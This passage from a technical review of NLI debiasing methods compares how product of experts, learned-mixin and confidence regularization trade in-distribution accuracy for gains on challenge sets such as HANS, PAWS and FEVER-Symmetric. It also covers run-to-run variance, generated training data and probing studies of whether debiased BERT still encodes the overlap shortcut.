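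| HANS, average | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 2.4 | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 69.1 ± 1.2 |

The product of experts lost 1.5 points of accuracy on the matched development set, close to the 1.3 that Clark and colleagues found. Learned-mixin lost 0.3, and confidence regularization lost nothing. Confidence regularization gained 7 points on HANS according to the paper's abstract and text, but 8.0 according to the averages in its table. The product of experts gained 8.1.

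| Debiased for hypothesis cues, accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Learned-mixin | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched dev | 84.3 ± 0.3 | 80.5 ± 0.4 | 83.5 ± 0.4 | 84.6 ± 0.2 |
| Matched test | 84.6 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 84.1 |
| Mismatched dev | 84.7 ± 0.1 | 81.2 ± 0.4 | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 85.0 ± 0.2 |
| Mismatched test | 83.3 | 80.4 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| MNLI-hard, matched | 76.8 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 78.3 |
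| MNLI-hard, mismatched | 75.9 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 77.3 |

Here learned-mixin lost 3.8 points on the matched development set and gained 2.4 on the matched part of MNLI-hard, while the product lost only 0.8 and gained 3.0. The test scores show that single runs can mislead. The product's score fell by 1.8 points on the matched test set but rose by 0.8 on the mismatched one, although both development averages fell by nearly a point.

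Utama and colleagues also tested the methods on FEVER, where a system reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. The shortcut is to predict the label from the wording of the claim. Both versions of the challenge set, FEVER-Symmetric, are written so that this wording can mislead a model. The table includes an older method that weights training examples by how strongly word sequences in the claim correlate with the labels.

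| Accuracy (%) | FEVER dev | Symmetric, version 1 | Symmetric, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.8 ± 0.1 | 57.9 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 0.6 |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1 ± 0.7 | 60.4 ± 2.4 | 64.9 ± 1.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.3 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.5 | 65.5 ± 0.7 |
| Weighting by claim wording | 85.5 ± 0.3 | 61.7 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 86.4 ± 0.2 | 60.5 ± 0.4 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |

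Some of the lost accuracy looks like a side effect of the debiasing method rather than a necessary result of making the model more robust. On FEVER, the two methods that lost over two points of in-distribution accuracy gained no more on the challenge sets than the weighting method, which lost 0.3 points.

### Lost training signal

In a product model trained on MNLI to counter the overlap shortcut, Utama and colleagues found that most of the lost accuracy came from the pairs that the bias-only model solves, which have little effect on the main model's training. When they added the bias-only model back at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to BERT's original level, but HANS accuracy fell back to its original low level.

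This experiment shows where the loss occurs, but not why. The main model may never have learned the content of those pairs, or it may have learned what it could, and the answers to the remaining pairs had been coming from overlap. The bias-only model would restore the lost accuracy in either case.

The comparison with confidence regularization is better evidence that the accuracy loss comes from a lack of training signal. That method used the same bias-only model and reached almost the same HANS average as the product, but it kept training on pairs that the bias-only model had solved, with softened targets, and its MNLI accuracy was 1.5 points higher. So BERT could reach about 69% on HANS without losing those 1.5 points. However, similar HANS scores don't prove equal reliance on overlap, since a model might still use overlap on ordinary MNLI pairs, which look quite different from the HANS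 templates.

The amount of signal lost also depends on which pairs are affected. The overlap model predicted only 12% of MNLI examples with a confidence above 0.8, but many of these are entailments with high overlap. A main model that gets little training on them may become worse at recognizing that kind of entailment, whereas removing a random 12% of such a large dataset would probably do little harm.

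### Shortcut features that also carry meaning

A bias-only model can label an example correctly by using knowledge that the task requires. Given the premise "The shop is open" and the hypothesis "The shop is closed", a classifier that ignores word order can label the pair a contradiction because it has learned that "open" and "closed" are opposites. The product of experts treats this pair like one that the classifier solved by relying on a writing habit, so the main model learns less from it.

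He and colleagues make this argument about their own order-free bias-only model, whose features, they write, encode "a distribution of possible meanings". Debiasing against this model lowered Decomposable Attention's accuracy on SNLI by 22.7 points. Decomposable Attention uses little besides the words themselves, so it has hardly anything left to learn once the bias-only model has accounted for them. BERT, which can also use word order and context, lost 6.1 points.

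The overlap results support the same conclusion. Clark and colleagues used five simple features and made their bias-only model give equal probabilities to neutral and contradiction, so it could only help separate entailment from the other two labels. BERT lost 1.3 points when trained with their product of experts. The overlap model of He and colleagues also used vectors for the shared and unshared words and could predict all three labels, and BERT lost 2.8 points. The two experiments also differ in other ways, such as the length of training, so the features may not account for all of the difference.

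He and colleagues found further evidence in their test with planted label names. Deleting exactly the pairs whose label name gave away the answer resulted in higher accuracy than training the main model in a product with a bias-only model that read the whole hypothesis. They explain that the bias-only model had also captured other features, which the main model then could not fully learn. Some of these features were probably real information, and others were SNLI's usual writing habits. Both kinds still predicted labels in the test data, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the loss came from each.

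A narrower bias-only model should reduce this kind of loss, but it may miss part of the shortcut, especially when researchers know only roughly where the shortcut is.

### Shortcuts that predict the label

The remaining cause would exist even with unlimited training data and a perfect bias-only model. Suppose a task has two equally common labels, and the content of the examples settles 80% of them. For the other 20%, the content leaves both labels equally likely, but the shortcut points to the right one 80% of the time. A model that uses the shortcut on these cases gets 80% of them right, and one that ignores it gets 50%. The difference in overall accuracy is:

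0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06

Ignoring the shortcut therefore lowers accuracy by 6 points, whichever method researchers use. On a challenge set where the shortcut is right half the time, ignoring it does not affect accuracy. If the shortcut is right 20% of the time, ignoring it raises accuracy by 6 points, because the loss is 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.06. The same change in the model can thus cause both the loss on one test set and the gain on the other.

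More generally, let r be the content of an example, s its shortcut features and k a possible label. On data like the training data, the best possible accuracy with both kinds of information is at least as high as with content alone:

E[maxₖ P(k | r, s)] ≥ E[maxₖ P(k | r)]

Here E is the average over examples. The two sides are equal only if knowing the shortcut never improves on the best guess from the content. In the earlier example, where overlap raised the probability of entailment from 30% to 63%, the ordinary model labels about 63% of such pairs correctly on matched data, while a correctly debiased model labels about 37% correctly.

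This calculation applies only to models that use the shortcut well. An ordinary model may also follow the shortcut to a wrong answer when the content would have given the right one. Correcting this raises accuracy even on ordinary test data, and can offset part of the loss.

The number of cases that the content leaves undecided depends on the model as well as the data. A network that ignores word order cannot determine who visited whom, so it has to rely on cues for many pairs that BERT can classify from their content. If the undecided share were 5% instead of 20%, the loss in the example would be 1.5 points. This may be another reason weaker models lose more.

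Clark and colleagues' planted token gives the cleanest demonstration because the token has no meaning. When it stayed informative at test time, the ordinary model beat the product by about five points. Nobody has directly measured the share of undecided pairs for the natural shortcuts in MNLI, so the 6-point example is an illustration rather than an estimate.

### How far confidence regularization avoids the loss

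Confidence regularization was at least as accurate as ordinary training on the MNLI and FEVER development sets. Distillation may be part of the reason. Utama and colleagues also measured MNLI accuracy when they tested the parts of their method separately on HANS.

| Accuracy (%) | MNLI matched dev | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Distillation without flattening | 84.6 | 64.4 |
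| Reweighting with the flattened probability | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 69.1 |

The full method scored 0.3 points lower on MNLI than distillation alone. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so it may be chance, but it could also be a small loss in accuracy that the benefit of distillation hides. A fairer comparison with the product would give the product a distilled teacher as well.

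The method also made BERT's confidence more realistic. Utama and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_g (n_g / n) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of predictions in group g and n is the total. On the matched development set, the error was 9.0 for ordinary BERT, 9.9 for learned-mixin, 7.7 for the product and 5.4 for confidence regularization. On the mismatched set, it was 8.5, 9.5, 7.6 and 5.6. BERT was overconfident and confidence regularization trains it to be less confident, so one would expect the error to fall.

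The claim that the loss is avoidable is harder to defend on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where a system decides whether two questions are duplicates. The shortcut is again word overlap. The challenge set, PAWS, contains pairs of questions that use nearly the same words, but most of the pairs are not duplicates.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Learned-mixin | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
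|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP dev, duplicates | 88.4 ± 0.3 | 77.5 ± 0.7 | 80.8 ± 0.2 | 85.0 ± 0.7 |
| QQP dev, non-duplicates | 92.5 ± 0.3 | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 93.5 ± 0.1 | 91.5 ± 0.4 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 ± 0.3 | 69.7 ± 4.3 | 71.0 ± 2.3 | 91.0 ± 1.8 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8 ± 0.4 | 51.7 ± 4.3 | 49.9 ± 2.3 | 19.8 ± 1.3 |

Every method lost accuracy on duplicates. The table has no overall scores, but *DBR* (2025), in a later comparison of debiasing methods, lists overall QQP accuracy as 91.0% for BERT and 86.6% for learned-mixin. Both figures fit the table if about 37% of the development pairs are duplicates. With that share, the product scores about 88.8% and confidence regularization about 89.1%. Each therefore loses roughly two points, and the advantage that confidence regularization had on MNLI almost disappears.

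It also gained much less in return for those two points. In the same comparison, learned-mixin scores 56.8% on PAWS as a whole, which implies that about 28% of the PAWS pairs are duplicates. At that share, overall PAWS accuracy rises from about 34% to 40% with confidence regularization and to 56% with the product. Even 56% is poor, since a system that always answered "not a duplicate" would score about 72%.

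Utama and colleagues trace the loss of accuracy to the training data. Overlap features alone are enough to classify almost 80% of the QQP training examples correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing. For 53% of the examples, the bias-only model is both right and more than 80% confident. Confidence regularization flattens the targets for those examples almost completely. If the teacher gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and the bias weight is also 0.9, the new target is only about 0.55 against 0.45. For about half the data, then, the targets still favor the right label, but only slightly.

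A shortcut that solves so many examples may also help with pairs whose content doesn't settle the label. Product of experts missed more duplicates but made fewer mistakes on non-duplicates, which looks like the result of a model no longer relying on word overlap. Confidence regularization lost accuracy on both groups, which seems to fit a weak training signal better. Neither pattern is proof, because a model can lose training signal and a useful cue at the same time.

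Adding some counterexamples to the training data helped. Utama and colleagues added up to 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training set and tested on about 10,000 others. As they added more, BERT improved on non-duplicates and slowly got worse on duplicates. The product-of-experts method exaggerated this shift, reaching 93% on non-duplicates but losing much of its accuracy on duplicates. With all 2,500 pairs, confidence regularization scored 77.05% overall, against 71.63% for ordinary BERT.

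### Generated training data

Another way to avoid the loss is to supply more examples that a model can't solve with the shortcut. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022), Wu, Gardner and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 large to write new NLI pairs. They kept only pairs for which a RoBERTa-large classifier gave the intended label a high probability, then removed those that strengthened known shortcuts.

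To find such pairs, they tested whether each surface feature occurred unusually often with a label. Their list of features included single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. If n pairs have a feature and a fraction p̂ of them have a certain label, the statistic is:

z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n)

If a word appears in 900 pairs and 400 of them are contradictions, p̂ is 0.444 and z is about 7, far higher than chance would produce. The filter builds the dataset in batches. For each label, it finds the features with the highest z in the data accepted so far and rejects new pairs that combine one of those features with that label. Without extra training to avoid shortcuts, the generator had learned so many shortcuts from SNLI that the filter rejected about 85% of its output.

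Wu and colleagues compared three ways to combine the new data with the old. Z-Aug keeps all the original data and adds generated pairs chosen to offset its shortcuts. Par-Z filters the original and generated data separately, then merges them. Seq-Z filters the original data first, then adds generated pairs chosen to suit the data that remain. They trained BERT-base on each version with standard training. The figures are averages over five runs, and the MNLI columns use the matched development data.

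| Accuracy (%) | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 83.87 | 76.39 | 54.36 ± 2.56 | 90.45 | 80.34 |
| Z-Aug | 84.72 | 78.95 | 62.57 ± 5.91 | 90.67 | 81.78 |
| Par-Z | 82.48 | 78.88 | 65.11 ± 5.62 | 88.11 | 82.81 |
| Seq-Z | 82.55 | 78.88 | 67.69 ± 3.53 | 88.08 | 82.82 |

Z-Aug raised BERT's in-distribution accuracy and its score on every challenge test, so improving on these tests does not always require losing in-distribution accuracy. But Z-Aug also nearly doubled the number of training pairs, and larger models wrote and checked the added ones. The extra data could raise accuracy without any debiasing, and might hide a loss caused by relying less on shortcuts.

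The comparison between Z-Aug and Seq-Z is more informative, because both MNLI versions contain about 744,000 pairs. Seq-Z also removes shortcut-supporting pairs from the original data. Its HANS average was 5.1 points higher than Z-Aug's, though the HANS scores varied widely between runs. Its MNLI accuracy was 2.2 points lower, which a smaller training set cannot explain. Seq-Z may instead teach the model less about cues that still predict labels in ordinary test data, or its generated pairs may be worse than the original pairs they replace.

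The loss was avoidable in some of these experiments even without generated data. In a single run with tuned settings, Wu and colleagues trained BERT with the product on the original SNLI data. It scored 90.25% on SNLI and 82.92% on SNLI-hard. Its SNLI-hard score was slightly better than Seq-Z's, and it lost only 0.2 points on SNLI, compared with 2.4 for Seq-Z. On MNLI, their product model scored 84.39%, half a point above ordinary training, whereas Utama and colleagues had measured a loss of 0.8 points with the hypothesis shortcut. The product's effect on in-distribution accuracy evidently depends a good deal on its settings.

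Combining the methods partly restored the trade-off on SNLI. The product-of-experts model trained on Seq-Z data had the highest SNLI-hard score, 84.48%, but the lowest SNLI score, 87.65%. On MNLI, the product-of-experts model trained on Z-Aug data raised both ordinary accuracy, to 85.22%, and MNLI-hard accuracy, to 80.49%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) tested its debiasing method, ICD, against ordinary fine-tuning. ICD did better on HANS and PAWS and kept in-domain performance level. Scores on MMLU, BBH and TruthfulQA, which measure general ability, did not fall either. A competing method that relies on prior knowledge of the shortcuts did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS. The result for ICD is consistent with stronger models losing less accuracy because they can judge more examples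 by their content, but it doesn't isolate model strength as the cause.

A small loss of accuracy may also mean that little debiasing took place. Mathew reports that SNLI accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10% with ELECTRA-small, a 14-million-parameter model. The difference is about 20 of the 9,824 test pairs, well within chance variation. The model's agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. Mathew gives that classifier's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another, and the paper's curve of accuracy against debiasing strength comes from a simulation. The paper therefore adds little evidence that models can be debiased with little loss of accuracy.

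*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) checks whether a trained model uses a feature before trying to remove its influence, which could prevent needless losses. A language model rewrites examples to remove the feature while keeping the correct label, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probabilities change. On MNLI, this test confirmed nine of ten candidate features for BERT and six for RoBERTa, which did not rely on the contradiction cues that BERT used. Retraining the classifier's last layer on data balanced for the confirmed features raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.58 points. On sentiment classification, the test found no feature that the model exploited, and debiasing against the correlated features did not help. In such a case, a method like the product could still remove useful training signal even though the model does not rely on the shortcut.

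## What a higher HANS score consists of

Most of the HANS scores so far are averages over entailed and non-entailed pairs. Such an average can rise because a model reads the sentences better, or because it has become less likely to answer "entailment" for any pair. Ordinary BERT answers "entailment" for about 86% of HANS pairs, although only half of them are entailed, so its score could rise a lot for the second reason.

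### Gains on non-entailed pairs, losses on entailed ones

Sanh and colleagues report accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs separately, averaged over six runs. Their product of experts, with TinyBERT as the bias-only model, raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 10.0% to 35.7% for the subsequence heuristic and from 17.8% to 53.5% for the constituent heuristic. Accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 99.2% to 85.9% for subsequence and from 99.4% to 85.6% for constituent. It fell most on entailed pairs for lexical overlap, from 99.5% to 71.9%.

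Let e be a model's accuracy on entailed pairs and n its accuracy on non-entailed ones. HANS has equal numbers of each, so the overall score is (e + n)/2, and the share of pairs that the model labels "entailment" is (e + 1 − n)/2. The table applies these formulas to the BERT results of Sanh and colleagues and of Clark and colleagues, who averaged over eight runs.

| BERT on HANS (%) | Entailed | Non-entailed | Average | Answers "entailment" |
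|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark: ordinary training | 98.4 | 26.4 | 62.4 | 86.0 |
| Clark: reweighting by 1 − b(y) | 77.7 | 60.6 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| Clark: product of experts | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 | 46.8 |
| Clark: learned-mixin | 98.1 | 29.9 | 64.0 | 84.1 |
| Clark: learned-mixin with entropy penalty | 96.1 | 36.2 | 66.1 | 79.9 |
| Sanh: ordinary training | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 | 85.7 |
| Sanh: product of experts | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 | 62.4 |
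| Sanh: product plus 0.3 × ordinary loss | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 | 76.6 |

Two of these models have the same average, 67.9%, but behave quite differently. Clark and colleagues' product model rejects about a third of the entailed pairs. Sanh and colleagues' model with the added ordinary loss rejects only about one in twenty, but accepts most of the non-entailed pairs.

The result was even more lopsided when Sanh and colleagues used a larger bias-only model, replacing TinyBERT with a BERT of 41.4 million parameters. The main model then got 97% of the non-entailed pairs right but only 3% of the entailed ones, and its MNLI accuracy was 28%, below random guessing. The score on the non-entailed half, where ordinary BERT fails, would look excellent on its own.

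Clark and colleagues' scores for each heuristic show where the product's average gain came from.

| Clark and colleagues, BERT (%) | Ordinary: entailed / non-entailed | Average | Product: entailed / non-entailed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96.3 / 49.0 | 72.7 | 53.7 / 81.3 | 67.5 |
| Subsequence | 99.6 / 7.9 | 53.7 | 69.5 / 62.9 | 66.2 |
| Constituent | 99.3 / 22.3 | 60.8 | 70.9 / 69.2 | 70.1 |

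On lexical overlap pairs, the product model's average fell by about five points. Ordinary BERT already rejected half of the non-entailed pairs there, and the product model lost more accuracy on entailed pairs than it gained on non-entailed ones. All of the improvement came from the other two heuristics, where ordinary BERT had accepted almost every pair. Utama and colleagues' product model also gained almost nothing on lexical overlap.

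In Clark and colleagues' experiments, learned-mixin with the entropy penalty gained ten points on non-entailed pairs and lost only two on entailed ones, which seems to be the best trade-off of the methods they tested. But they tuned its penalty weight on the test set, in this case HANS itself, and its average was still three points below that of simple reweighting, which had nothing to tune.

### Reluctance and better reading

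Suppose a model gives each pair a score from 0 to 100 and answers "entailment" above a threshold. Its scores for entailed pairs are spread evenly between 60 and 100, and those for non-entailed pairs between 40 and 80. With a threshold of 50, the model gets all the entailed pairs right but only a quarter of the others, for an average of 62.5%. With a threshold of 70, the model gets three quarters of each kind right, for an average of 75%. The scores haven't changed, so the model is no better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. Better reading of syntax would move the two sets of scores apart, and the model could then reject more non-entailed pairs without rejecting more entailed ones.

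The theory of the product of experts predicts a change of threshold on HANS. At the lowest training loss, as Xiong and colleagues showed, the main model's probabilities are proportional to the ordinary ones divided by the bias-only model's. Treating neutral and contradiction as a single label N, with E for entailment, this gives:

log [p(E) / p(N)] = log [P(E) / P(N)] − log [b(E) / b(N)]

P is the ideal prediction from the whole pair, b the bias-only prediction and p the debiased one. In every HANS pair, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, so a bias-only model based on overlap gives similar probabilities for pairs within one heuristic. If it always gives entailment 0.9, the formula subtracts log 9 from every pair's log-odds of entailment. A pair to which the ordinary model gives a 95% probability of entailment drops to 68% and keeps its label, while a pair at 85% drops to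 39% and loses it. In effect, the ordinary model's threshold for labelling a pair "entailment" rises from 50% to 90%.

Real training may do more than this. The product gives counterexamples much larger gradients, and BERT could learn new distinctions from them. A standard measure from signal detection theory gives a rough check:

d′ = z(e) + z(n)

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a standard normal curve below which that proportion lies. If the scores of both kinds of pair follow normal curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between the curves, and moving only the threshold doesn't change it. For Clark and colleagues' BERT, d′ is about 1.5 after ordinary training, 1.0 after reweighting and 0.9 after the product. For Sanh and colleagues' BERT, it is 1.5 after ordinary training and 1.0 after the product.

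These figures give no sign that debiasing made BERT better at telling the pairs apart, and a higher threshold alone could account for the gains. They don't prove that BERT got worse either, because d′ is unstable when an accuracy is close to 100%. If Clark and colleagues' ordinary BERT had scored 95% on entailed pairs instead of 98%, its d′ would also have been about 1.0.

He and colleagues saw their results more favourably, and reported large gains on non-entailed pairs with "little degradation" on entailed ones. They measured F1 instead of accuracy. For a given label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's answers with that label that are correct, and recall, the share of the pairs with that label that the model finds. Because HANS is half entailed, the two F1 scores are:

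F1(entailed) = 2e / (2 + e − n)

F1(non-entailed) = 2n / (2 + n − e)

A model that always answers "entailment" gets F1 scores of 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment, the same as their bias-only model with overlap features. Solving the two equations for e and n converts the published F1 scores into approximate accuracies.

| Model and heuristic | F1 entailed | F1 non-entailed | Accuracy entailed (%) | Accuracy non-entailed (%) |
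|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary, lexical overlap | 67.2 | 7.8 | 99 | 4 |
| BERT, product, lexical overlap | 77.4 | 70.9 | 87 | 62 |
| BERT, ordinary, subsequence | 66.7 | 0.4 | 100 | 0 |
| BERT, product, subsequence | 71.2 | 41.2 | 96 | 27 |
| BERT, ordinary, constituent | 68.1 | 11.9 | 100 | 6 |
| BERT, product, constituent | 75.8 | 61.0 | 94 | 47 |
| BERT, deletion, lexical overlap | 10.0 | 66.0 | 5 | 96 |
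| Decomposable Attention, ordinary, lexical overlap | 66.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Decomposable Attention, product, lexical overlap | 60.5 | 27.1 | 78 | 19 |

On lexical overlap pairs, BERT recognised fewer of the entailed pairs (87%, down from 99%), but its F1 for entailment rose by ten points because a larger share of its "entailment" answers were correct. The loss on entailed pairs therefore occurred in this experiment too, though it was smaller than in the other two.

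Decomposable Attention ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish entailed from non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. Yet its F1 on the non-entailed pairs rose from 0.5 to 27.1, while its average accuracy went from 50% to about 49%. The model predicted entailment less often without getting better at telling the two classes apart, which would look like progress if only the F1 score for non-entailed pairs were reported. Deleting the training pairs that the shortcut solves had a more extreme effect on BERT, which then labelled nearly every pair non-entailed and still averaged about 50%.

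With the product, however, He and colleagues' BERT does seem to have become better at telling the pairs apart. Its average on lexical overlap rose from about 52% to 75%, and d′ from roughly 0.6 to 1.4. Some of this gain may come from longer training, since they trained the debiased BERT for eight passes through the data and the ordinary one for four. In their survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), Du, He and colleagues note that longer fine-tuning made models considerably more robust in other experiments, even without debiasing. The ordinary BERT also scored unusually low on these pairs, which could be partly bad luck.

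### How much HANS scores vary between runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured how much chance can affect results. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the random starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MNLI development set, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS, they were reasonably consistent in every category except non-entailed lexical overlap, where accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Accuracy on pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0% to 66%.

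A 50-point spread in one of six equal categories can move the HANS average by about 8 points. The debiasing gains in the first table above range from 1.6 to 6.8 points, and Utama and colleagues' best methods gained about 8. Comparing one ordinary run with one debiased run could therefore show or hide a typical debiasing gain by chance.

The same variation probably explains much of the disagreement between published baselines. For ordinary BERT-base on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, the original HANS study reported 16%, He and colleagues' F1 scores imply about 4%, and Clark and colleagues measured 49%. These figures cover nearly the same range as the 100 runs. He and colleagues' HANS table gives no spread between runs, so it is hard to know how much of their large gain on these pairs would hold up in repeated runs. Debiasing with their hypothesis-only model, which can't detect overlap,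 produced a higher F1 on these pairs (79.8) than debiasing with the model built for overlap (70.9).

Averages over several runs are much safer. Sanh and colleagues' accuracy on non-entailed pairs had a standard deviation of about six points across six runs, both before and after debiasing. Accuracy rose by nearly 30 points, with a standard error of about 3.5, so the shift towards "non-entailment" is real. However, individual runs could still vary widely after debiasing. With the ordinary loss added back, accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs averaged 66.0%, with a standard deviation of 20.2 points. Clark and colleagues also noticed high variance with BERT, and suspected that their more complex methods made it worse.

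McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to training having many solutions with about the same loss, only some of which use syntax. Later work supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that did well on lexical overlap and the runs that failed lie in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Ordinary training therefore sometimes finds a better solution. Debiasing might work partly by making that outcome more likely, but none of these studies tested this.

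### Whether the shortcut is gone

A model could stop following the overlap rule but still represent overlap internally. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested this in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* using probes, small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a model's internal representation. Their procedure had four steps.

1. They trained BERT on MNLI, SNLI or FEVER, either normally or with one of several debiasing methods, five times each.
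2. They removed the final classifier and kept the vector that BERT computes for the whole sentence pair.
3. They labelled each pair by whether it had the shortcut feature. For overlap, this meant that every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. For the subsequence shortcut, the hypothesis had to be a subsequence of the premise, and for negation, it had to contain one of 27 negative words. They balanced the data so that half the pairs had the feature.
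4. They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

A probe's accuracy shows whether the information is present, but not how easy it is to find. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how briefly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Sending N labels with K equally likely values takes L_unif = N · log₂ K bits. With online coding, the sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at this rate, trains the probe on that block, uses its predictions to encode the next block, and then retrains on everything sent so far:

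L_online = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the probability the probe gives after training on the first i blocks. If the probe learns quickly, it soon gives the correct labels high probabilities and the code is short. The compression is C = L_unif / L_online, where a higher value means the feature is easier to extract. For the 18,542 overlap training pairs from MNLI, a compression of 3.2 shortens the code from 18,542 bits to about 5,800, and a compression of 4.9 shortens it to about 3,800.

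| BERT trained on MNLI | Compression, overlap | HANS non-entailed, lexical overlap (%) | Compression, subsequence | HANS non-entailed, subsequence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained, no NLI training | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 38.9 ± 18.8 | 3.2 ± 0.3 | 6.5 ± 3.0 |
| Product, TinyBERT | 3.6 ± 0.3 | 63.5 ± 5.5 | 3.9 ± 0.5 | 13.2 ± 4.2 |
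| Confidence regularization | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 53.2 ± 14.2 | 4.3 ± 0.4 | 18.4 ± 5.9 |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 75.3 ± 4.8 | 4.6 ± 0.4 | 45.9 ± 6.9 |
| The same, both models trained together | 4.9 ± 0.3 | 74.0 ± 5.8 | 4.7 ± 0.2 | 57.6 ± 9.6 |

Ordinary training on MNLI made overlap easier to extract than it was in the pretrained model, and every debiasing method made it easier still. The effect grew with stronger debiasing, as compression rose when Mendelson and Belinkov raised the focal loss exponent γ from 1 to 4.

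Outside MNLI's overlap features, the pattern is less regular. On SNLI, confidence regularization and one version of the focal loss improved HANS scores while making overlap slightly harder to extract. On MNLI, negation words were about as easy to extract from the debiased models as from the ordinary one. Mendelson and Belinkov also correlated compression with improvement on the challenge set, across the debiased models for each shortcut and dataset. Six of the seven correlations were positive, between 0.29 and 0.76, but each was computed from only six to eight models, and none would pass a conventional 5% significance test alone. The evidence that debiasing on MNLI makes overlap easier to extract than ordinary training does is firmer than the evidence that the most robust models encode the shortcut most clearly.

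Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that fairer predictions are a poor guide to what a model represents, but they acknowledge that the extra information may help. For example, checking whether the words of a hypothesis are related in the right way involves detecting that they all occur in the premise.

A probe also measures what information the vector contains, and the classifier may not use all of it. A model that classifies every pair by its meaning could still clearly encode word overlap in its vectors. Testing whether the classifier uses the overlap information would take an intervention, such as removing that information from the vector and seeing which answers change.

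The results by class suggest a third reading, that BERT still uses overlap but gives it less weight, or even counts it against entailment. A model that has become biased against answering "entailment" when overlap is high has to detect that overlap. The product and the focal loss both depend on how well the shortcut predicts each pair's label, so they encourage the main model to represent the shortcut precisely, in order to correct for it. Mendelson and Belinkov's measure of robustness can't rule this reading out, because their HANS figures cover only the non-entailed half, where a bias against "entailment" always helps.

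They also used nine standard probes to test whether the debiased models had learned more about language in general, including tense, the number of the subject and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. If debiasing made BERT read syntax better, one might expect results on these probes to improve. Average compression on the swapped-words probe was 1.67 for debiased models, 1.61 for the ordinary one and 2.41 for BERT before any NLI training. Most of the other differences between debiased and ordinary models were about as small. These results offer little support for the idea that debiased models encode much more syntax, though the probes are not designed for the distinctions in HANS.

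### HANS scores of newer models

BERT's scores are a poor guide to what later models can do. Even among models of its generation and size, the choice of model mattered more than debiasing. Du and colleagues cite a comparison in which RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by around 20% on HANS. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.6% on HANS and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.5%. Both scored about 99% on entailed pairs but only 42.3% and 43.4%, respectively, on non-entailed ones. Both are small open models from 2024, so the strongest systems of 2026 may not show the same gap.

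## Whether debiasing for one shortcut helps with others

Most early studies could not confirm or refute the common summary of this research, that debiasing helps only with the shortcut it targets, because they scored each model only on the test that matched its target. Utama and colleagues' study of confidence regularization, for example, used HANS for the models debiased for word overlap and MNLI-hard for the models debiased for hypothesis cues. This approach misses off-target effects, which are changes, good or bad, on a shortcut or skill that the debiasing did not target.

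### Three shortcuts, seven tests

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, made many of the missing comparisons. They trained BERT-base on MNLI, debiasing each model for one of three shortcuts, and scored every model on every test. They reused Clark and colleagues' 2019 bias-only model for word overlap. Their bias-only model for hypothesis cues was RoBERTa-base trained on the hypotheses alone, and the one for sentence length was a classifier trained on the two lengths, their mean and their difference. The length classifier reached only 41.3% on MNLI, about six points better than always choosing the most frequent label.

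Besides HANS, their tests included:

- SNLI-hard, the SNLI counterpart of MNLI-hard.
- Surface patterns, about 370 MNLI pairs whose hypotheses contain a pattern that points to the wrong label.
- Misleading words, about 650 pairs whose individual words strongly suggest a wrong label.
- Lexical inference, where a few changed words decide the label, for example when one is the opposite of the other.
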